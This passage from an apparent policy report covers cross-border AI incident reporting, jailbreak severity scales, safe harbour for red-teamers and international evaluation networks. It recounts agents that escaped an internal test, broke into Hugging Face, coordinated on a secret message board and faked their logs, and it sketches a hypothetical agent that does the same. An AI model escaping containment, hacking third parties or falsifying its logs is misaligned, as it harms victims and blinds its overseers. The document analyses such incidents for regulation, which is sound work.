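| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Two months of specialist work, reported in confidence | Zero |

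Her jailbreak therefore scores well below the maximum. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards across many offensive tasks. The developer may raise the calculated level, for instance if it has no quick way to block the technique, but may not lower it.

The score can change even if the model doesn't. If someone posts the prompt online, discoverability rises from zero to the maximum. If another company releases a free model that writes the same attacks without a jailbreak, capability gain falls to zero and the rating becomes CJS-0, whatever the other three scores are. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today any scanner can find the flaw. A rating sent abroad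 should therefore include the date it was assigned.

Such a rating is easy to share because it contains no prompt, code or personal data. It would also have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about the Amazon report. The finding in that report would score at or near CJS-0 if, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, weaker models could do the same. Anthropic drafted the scale straight after that dispute, and the scale unsurprisingly favours its side, but measuring what an attacker gains is still sensible.

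Resilient Cyber raises two objections. The first is that the criteria ignore where the model is running, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The second is that the companies that own the scale would be grading their own models. The author helped found a rival scoring project at OWASP, a non-profit for software security, but both objections are still valid. They also have precedent, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't measure whether attackers are using a flaw.

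The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for a toxin has no rating on it. It omits the number of developers affected, which a sender needs to decide whom to warn. The score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, accounts for this number. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). With several competing scales, a recipient abroad would have to translate between them, so for now the sender should give the reasons for a rating along with the number.

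### Safe harbour stops at the border

Researchers want a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith reporting. They want it because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and entering a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries. In March 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers' existing promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, which many security programmes exclude.

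Each kind of promise binds only certain people:

| Promise | Whom it binds | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safe-harbour policy | That developer | Prosecutors, and other companies whose systems the test reached |
| The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers | Federal prosecutors, as internal guidance | State prosecutors, private plaintiffs and other countries |
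| Belgium's law protecting ethical hackers who report promptly and meet other conditions | Belgian authorities and courts | Prosecutors and plaintiffs abroad |

Suppose a researcher in Brussels tests an American developer's agent, which runs on servers in Virginia, and the agent gets into a Canadian company's files. Belgian law may protect her at home if she reports the flaw in time, but it has no force in Virginia or Canada. The developer's permission is more useful abroad, because hacking crimes usually involve access without the system owner's permission. But the developer can't authorize access to the Canadian company's files, and that company could complain to the police or sue.

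A researcher may also run a legal risk by keeping what she finds. In Britain it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A red-teamer there who saves a model's bomb-making instructions would probably argue that safety research is a reasonable excuse, but an American company's policy can't determine whether it is. A foreign developer's promise also can't protect a researcher in Shanghai who breaks China's rule by sending an undisclosed flaw to CERT/CC.

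An international agreement could close some of these gaps. Until one exists, a researcher can reduce her legal risk by getting written permission from the developer that explicitly covers jailbreaks, and by using only her own accounts and invented data. She should also stop as soon as the test reaches someone else's system, because that system's owner has not given her permission.

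## Reporting one incident to several regulators

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can usually decide whether to report it, but the company that built the model is often legally required to. Several laws require developers to report certain incidents. Each law has its own reporting authority and deadline, and one failure can fall under more than one law.

### The deadlines as they stand in December 2026

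| Rule | What the company must report | When the clock starts | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The company learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The company becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours | A data-protection authority |
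| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The company discovers it | 15 days | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | The company concludes, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The AI Act requires incident reports only "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who don't sign it must still report incidents and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the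 environment. Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). After the first report, the company must send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

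Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A regulation that amended the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same regulation put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This should spare such companies from dealing with national regulators over the same product.

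Under the GDPR, a company is "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that the breach has affected personal data. It must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A company whose European head office is in the EU notifies the authority in that country. Under the EDPB's 2023 guidance, a company with no EU office must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, which could mean 27 notices or more. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying authorities to 96 hours and no longer requiring notices of lower-risk breaches, but the proposal is not yet law.

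California's law has applied since January 2026, and large developers that break it face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. The statute, as published by the State of California, covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, wherever the harm occurs, so a developer may have to report a failure in Munich to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use. A foreign victim could therefore file a report, although Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports.

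New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers don't have to report to New York until January, but the new office has already opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Both state laws also require a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

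The laws do not cover the same models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its top group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while both state laws start at 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds can cause an incident that is reportable under the AI Act but not under either state law.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage without delay. At its first formal meeting, days later, the task force chose Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day.

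Under these practices, a developer should do more than the state laws require. It should preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what its agents did and find the root cause. It should then write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. The practices also include channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies, and define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

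The word "immediately" sets no deadline in hours, and the demand has no statute behind it, so it carries no fine of its own. A developer would still be unwise to ignore it, since the same government cut off Fable 5 in June with a single letter. Until Michael's process is ready, a developer can report through the agencies' channels and record when it did so.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the rules

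In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The public did not learn whose models had carried out the attack until 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

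California's reporting law produced none of this information. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California and New York. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* lists four kinds. One is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and another is loss of control that does so. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The last kind needs no harm, but three things must all be true:

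- The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the break-in arguably met the condition about evaluations, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a sealed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the condition on deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. They thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

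A voluntary investigation then supplied some of the missing evidence. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deception, and it came out more than two weeks after Snow spoke. METR also found that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they wanted the answers.

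Snow may still have been right, because these facts don't establish whether catastrophic risk had increased. The office defended the law in a statement to Mission Local, saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But the duty to file a first report should not depend on the results of an investigation, as Arnold and Llerena had argued before the results in this case existed.

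The investigation had limits that a regulator would probably not have accepted. It covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem, so their report contains a lot about the agents but very little about the company. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May, previously undisclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

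OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI, but that doesn't show that it was required to. The Commission does not appear to have published the notice, so outsiders can't judge how complete it was. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. This argument matters here because one of the two models involved was unreleased. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

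California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). The state is using a subpoena and a lawsuit to pursue facts it might have received within 15 days under a broader reporting law.

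OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53, a law it once opposed. Its proposal would cover models in training or evaluation whose conduct could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This wording closely fits the Hugging Face case, but it would probably miss the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live government website, because the model used a public form and compromised no confidential information. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall outside it for the same reason.

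### One incident, seven deadlines

Suppose the American developer of Kestrel 5, the imaginary model behind the hotel-booking example, has its European head office in Dublin and customers in California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, an engineer discovers that an agent running Kestrel 5 left an internal test over the weekend. The agent broke into a Munich hospital's booking system, posted on a public website a file of support messages from 3,000 of the developer's European customers, and then altered its own activity log. Nobody seems to be hurt.

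The developer's lawyers count every deadline from Monday morning, to be safe:

| Deadline | Whom to tell | Is the report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, at once | The federal government | The White House demands it, but no statute does |
| Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority (both state laws) | Only if someone is in imminent danger |
| Wednesday 13 January | AI Office | Only if the disruption is serious and irreversible and the booking system counts as critical infrastructure |
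| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | Irish Data Protection Commission | Yes, because customers' messages are public |
| Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. | New York's new office | Doubtful |
| Saturday 16 January | AI Office | Very probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 26 January | California's Office of Emergency Services | Doubtful |

An EU regulation on time limits would probably move the Saturday deadline to Monday, but it may not apply to a voluntary code, so reporting by Friday is safer.

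The hospital is missing from the table because none of these rules expressly requires the developer to warn it. The developer should still call the hospital on Monday morning, because the hospital needs the warning more than anyone else and has its own 72-hour deadline to notify a German authority once it learns of a breach.

It is unclear whether the states would require reports, for the same reason as in the Hugging Face case. The altered log suggests deception, but lawyers could disagree about whether the agent has shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Slightly different facts would change which reports are required. If a patient died because the booking system failed, both states would almost certainly require a report, and the EU Code's ten-day deadline for a death would apply. If the agent had never touched the customers' messages, the developer might not have to report to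 the Irish regulator, however alarming the agent's conduct.

The reporting periods can also start at different times. If analysts first notice the altered log at noon on Wednesday, the developer could argue that it had no reason to suspect a critical safety incident until then, and that New York's deadline is noon on Saturday. The developer can avoid this dispute by counting from Monday, and both state laws let it amend its first report.

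All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but under a 72-hour rule of this kind, a report at the end of September would still have been on time. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets longer to report, and shortening the deadline doesn't fix that.

To save time, the developer can write one page of facts on Monday and attach it to every form. The page should cover what the agent did and when, which model it ran, whom it affected, what the developer doesn't yet know, and when each fact came to light. It should leave out the customers' messages, for the privacy-law reasons given earlier. It should also avoid phrases such as "loss of control" and "serious incident", because each has a legal meaning in at least one of the four regimes. The developer can argue about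 classification in the forms. California and New York ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

### What a regulator may pass abroad

After these reports, the AI Office, the Irish regulator and perhaps two American states would each have part of the information about the incident, but they have limited freedom to share it with each other.

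Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep trade secrets and other confidential information to themselves. Its fifth paragraph lets them share such information with "regulatory authorities" of non-EU countries that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should use this provision, because the AI Office will soon hold information that matters to American security. But the provision may not cover Britain's AI Security Institute or CAISI, which test models but don't regulate anyone, or California's emergency office, which belongs to a state rather than a national government.

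Under California's law, officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The law doesn't list any foreign authority. It doesn't expressly forbid sending a report abroad either, but a cautious official would read the list as complete. A report could still reach the British government through the federal government, if officials in both California and Washington chose to forward it. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even lawmakers' copies may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

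From 2027, California will also publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The first summary will probably offer foreign readers little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

New York has the most open rule. Under New York State's *Section 1422* (2026), its office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and that phrase isn't limited to American ones. The section exempts a forwarded report from New York's own freedom-of-information law, but it can't stop a foreign government from releasing its copy, so New York would want a written promise of confidentiality first. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential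 reports to other American states over a platform that financial regulators already use. Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office can also make rules about sharing plans and information gathered after an incident. A foreign safety institute that wants to receive reports could ask now to be included in those rules.

No general legal gateway lets regulators share reports across the three AI laws. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento who recognise a dangerous pattern can't simply forward the file to each other. Developers have more freedom, because these confidentiality rules bind the authority that receives a report, not the company that wrote it. A developer can send its page of facts to every regulator, list the other recipients in the cover letter and agree in writing that they may discuss it. That consent may not extend California's list of permitted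 recipients, but it removes the objection about trade secrets, and regulators who already have the same page have less to keep confidential from each other.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In GovAI's September 2026 brief, Zaheed Kara concludes that current rules don't reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to make other companies' systems safer. The Hugging Face case supports all three points. California received no report under its law. The EU was notified, but its rules did not require an outside investigation or make OpenAI routinely share the lessons with its competitors.

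The table lists Kara's seven recommendations and what each might have changed in that case. The second column is inference, since the brief's summary doesn't apply the recommendations one by one.

| Recommendation | Possible effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the irregular activity it detected in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in would more clearly have been reportable |
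| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and response |
| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face might have known at once whom to call |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators would have had more to check the faked logs against |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI might have told a regulator before it had the whole story |
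| Require repair plans, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would have received the lessons as a matter of course |

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits of the leading developers. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is not neutral, and an annual audit could easily have missed agents that were active for a few weeks.

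Of the recommendations, tracing agents would help cross-border reporting the most. A German company attacked by an unknown agent doesn't know which developer to warn, so it can't know which country's regulator is responsible. Tracing is also the hardest recommendation to carry out, because an agent that fakes its logs might also remove a label that identifies it.

#### Too many reports

The most obvious objection to reporting near misses is their volume. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a month and one in 10,000 crosses a limit without doing harm, that company alone has 100 near misses a month. California's office has to review every critical incident report that a developer files. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a scheme can become too broad to act on if it mixes up the purposes of sharing, reporting and response.

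Arnold and Llerena reasonably suggest asking companies for less at a time. Companies could report minor events periodically and in combined form, and send an immediate notice only for serious ones. That notice could be short, with the details to follow after the repair. A hundred near misses in one spreadsheet might even be more useful than a hundred separate forms, because patterns would be easier to see. The drawback is that an important warning among them might not reach regulators until the end of the quarter.

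#### Cost

A developer can write one incident report and send it to both California and New York, because the two states share a definition of an incident and a list of what a report must contain. The deadlines differ, but a company that meets New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15 days. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that the two states regulate the same risks under different rules, which creates friction without adding coherence. For incident reports, that criticism is only partly fair.

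Both laws also provide a way to reduce duplicate reporting. Each state may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that does so but fails to meet the document's standards violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable, although a state would first have to decide that the October practices, or whatever Michael designs, are strict enough.

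Kara's proposals would cost far more than a reporting form. Independent investigations take skilled people weeks, and storing the full records of thousands of agents is expensive. Limiting both to the most serious events would keep the cost proportionate, but someone would have to define "serious", which the present laws failed to do well.

#### Self-incrimination

A company that reports an incident candidly may be giving evidence to the authority that could prosecute it. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but not from California's attorney general, who enforces the law. New York's office has to consider sending reports to that state's attorney general. In Europe, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI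 Act*. Even if it does, officials can still use the facts in a report.

Germany has a stronger rule for data breaches. Under its data-protection act, the authorities need a company's consent to use its breach notice in proceedings to fine it. They can still investigate and impose a fine based on other evidence. A safe-harbour trial of the kind Kara recommends could borrow this rule.

OpenAI published its account in July and faced a lawsuit from the state by November, and other developers will have noticed. The case is weaker evidence for staying silent than it looks, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and OpenAI could hardly have hidden its involvement for long. But outsiders can't see a near miss inside a company's own systems, so a company that fears a fine can keep quiet with little risk. A duty to report near misses would therefore depend on companies' honesty more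 than any existing rule does, and legislators who adopt Kara's first recommendation without the safe harbour would probably get very few reports.

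## Exchanging results between governments

Regulators can seldom forward a company's report abroad, but governments also test models themselves and are freer to share what they learn. The ten members of an international network exchange methods and some results, and Britain and the United States share more with each other. Since September 2026 the United States and China have had an agreement to warn each other about AI incidents, though they have said little about how it will work.

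### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is coordinating the Network for 2026.

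The Network adopted its present name, which drops the word "safety", in December 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it now concentrates on the science of evaluation. Since the change, it has published explanations of how to test a model, but no judgments about which models are dangerous.

The Network isn't based on a treaty, so it can't compel a member to share a result. Membership also doesn't give an institute the legal right to pass on classified or confidential material. A British tester who wants to send a restricted result to Kenya needs the same permission they would need without the Network.

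Members don't quite agree on the Network's purpose either. UK AISI writes about building trust in AI and supporting its adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives CAISI, the American institute, the more national aims of promoting practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and advocating for American interests in the Network. An institute with those aims has less reason to share a finding that embarrasses an American developer, though there is no evidence that CAISI has withheld one.

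The Network's work on testing also mostly does not cover incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia and the United States both belong to the Network, but the Network's published guidance contains no procedure for one member to warn another about such an event.

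### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint tests. In the table, an "open-weight" model is one that anyone can download, and a "closed" model stays on its developer's servers.

| Exercise | Members | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight | Academic knowledge, invented claims about a supplied text, and performance in several languages |
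| February 2025 | All except the United States | Two open-weight models | Safety rules in ten languages |
| Third exercise, published in January 2026 | All except the United States | Open-weight and closed models | Agents that might leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

The first exercise was a pilot. Its organisers wanted to learn where the institutes' methods differed before they attempted anything larger.

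For the second, Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that the members wanted to know whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work. The ten languages included widely used ones, such as Mandarin and French, and others with much less training material, such as Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an AI judge then assessed the models' answers.

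The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. The judge's reliability matters to anyone receiving a foreign test result, because if the judge misreads refusals in Telugu, a model may look more dangerous in Telugu than in English even though it behaves the same in both. The testers concluded that they needed clearer instructions for the human reviewers and translations that fit the local culture.

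In the third exercise, Singapore led the tests on leaks and fraud, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Both sets of tests took their tasks from public benchmarks. The members focused on problems of method rather than the models' scores because agent testing was still new. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the exercise about how to test an agent, but it isn't a sound basis for ranking models.

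In these three exercises, the members mostly exchanged prompts, translations, scoring instructions, scores and advice, which are useful but also the easiest things to send. No exercise required a developer to reveal an unreleased model or a government to reveal a secret test.

The members may have used public material because they couldn't share anything else. In November 2024, the month of the first exercise, the British and American institutes published results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. The two institutes could therefore already exchange results on a closed, unreleased model, but they used an open-weight one with the Network, which supports this explanation.

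Restrictions probably narrowed the choice, but the members might have chosen the same public models and tasks without them. Public material suits an exercise about methods because every member can repeat the test and compare its answer with the others'. It also costs less, and a new institute can take part without first negotiating with a developer.

The United States did not take part in the second and third exercises, which is a bigger limitation. Most leading developers are American, and CAISI is the government body that deals with them most closely. The other nine members could still improve their methods, but they had less chance to learn what CAISI knew.

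### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus about testing, drawn partly from a meeting in San Diego two months earlier. UK AISI's account covers several that apply directly to reports to other countries. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report each evaluation separately, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, state how uncertain the result is, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

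The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished a fuller guide in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for evaluators who work for neither a government nor the developer. It covers tests that software grades, often with another AI model as the judge, and concentrates on existing tests.

Much of the guide concerns details that look minor but can make two countries' results impossible to compare. Suppose a model solves each task on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. An institute that reports the average success rate will report 20%. An institute that allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any one succeeds will report about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the scores might think the second institute had tested a much more dangerous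 model.

Four other details can change the meaning of a result:

- **The company running the model.** Different companies can serve the same model with different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Evaluators should record which company they used and any known settings.
- **Whether the safeguards were on.** A model that writes an attack with its safeguards off has shown an ability. If it does so with them on, it has also shown a flaw. Evaluators should record any jailbreak they tried and its effects.
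- **How much the evaluators practised.** They often adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model. The guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for this and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score, because practising on the final tasks can inflate the result.
- **Signs that the model knew about the test.** Some models remark that someone seems to be testing them, and may then behave differently. Evaluators should report such remarks, but a model that makes none may still be aware.

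The guide also tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs and the AI judge's reasoning about them. Together with the model version, code version and settings, these logs should let another institute work out why its own score differs. But the guide doesn't specify who else may see them.

Reproducibility can also conflict with secrecy. The guide suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that developers train models on them, but a foreign institute can't repeat a test it isn't allowed to see. An institute could keep its questions private and publish a sample, or let a trusted partner run the full set, but the Network has not made either a rule.

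The open questions in the February document include what evaluators should and shouldn't share. They also include whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability being tested could cause harm, how flexible a report template should be, what to test first when money is short, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

Three members have since offered partial answers, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's paper on what to share, discussed earlier, favours openness with exceptions. Singapore's paper is about testing complete systems in realistic conditions. The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first decide who will use the result and what finding would change what that person does next.

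The guide does not cover red-teaming, agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. These omissions are reasonable in a first guide for new evaluators, but the omitted topics cover most of the findings that someone would urgently need to send abroad. The guide gives an institute that finds a jailbreak in a foreign model a good list of settings to record, but no agreed way to describe the jailbreak's severity. The members plan to give agents particular attention next.

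### Working in pairs

Two governments can exchange more than ten can, because they need only one set of agreements and each knows who will receive the material. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. In their early joint tests, they ran separate but complementary evaluations, so each could use its own tasks without giving the other a copy. They also wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the Network's guide cites.

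Access before release is mostly arranged between one developer and one government. According to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, CAISI has agreements with the major American developers to test models before release. Britain's institute also gets early access to some American models, as it did when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards. In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments before release. None of these arrangements gives other members of the Network a right to the results. A Kenyan or Canadian official who wants them has to ask the institute that did the test, which may need the developer's permission to share them.

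#### Kimi K3 and open weights

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open-weight models are easier to assess jointly than closed ones.

Each institute can download the same file and confirm that it matches the other's copy. Neither needs an account that the developer could close, and the developer can't change the model during the work. Because the evaluators sign no confidentiality agreement to get the model, the developer has no contractual right to redact their report. They can also remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and run the model on an isolated government computer, which keeps a classified test secret from the developer.

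The test questions may still be classified, and a technical description of a successful attack may need an export licence. Large models need expensive hardware, which smaller institutes may not have. An institute that runs a model itself is also more likely to set it up badly and underestimate what it can do. The Network's guide therefore recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

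Open weights also make a serious finding harder to act on. The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak for every user at once. If two institutes find a dangerous ability in one of Moonshot's open-weight models, Moonshot could release a safer version, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have. Publishing the method would help anyone who has a copy. The two governments can therefore easily exchange the full result, but publishing it is much riskier.

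Britain and the United States can also study a Chinese open-weight model without China's cooperation. But they would need that cooperation if an agent from a Chinese company got into a British hospital's computer systems and they had to find out quickly what it was doing and who could stop it.

### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

People have proposed a channel for such cases since at least 2024, when an essay in Lawfare argued for an "AI hotline" or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. Governments took up the idea in 2026, after a year of break-ins and increasingly capable models.

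After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026).

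The two presidents agreed to the channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements, each of which has one sentence about the channel. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), and China's State Council promised one for "AI incidents". The United States expected the next session of the dialogue "by November", and China "in November".

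At a gala in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly about a serious incident involving its models, and that the two also plan to exchange good practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). He also expected the talks to cover checks before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither. A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after a warning.

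Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. Reuters' account of his remarks, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no comment from him about the incident channel.

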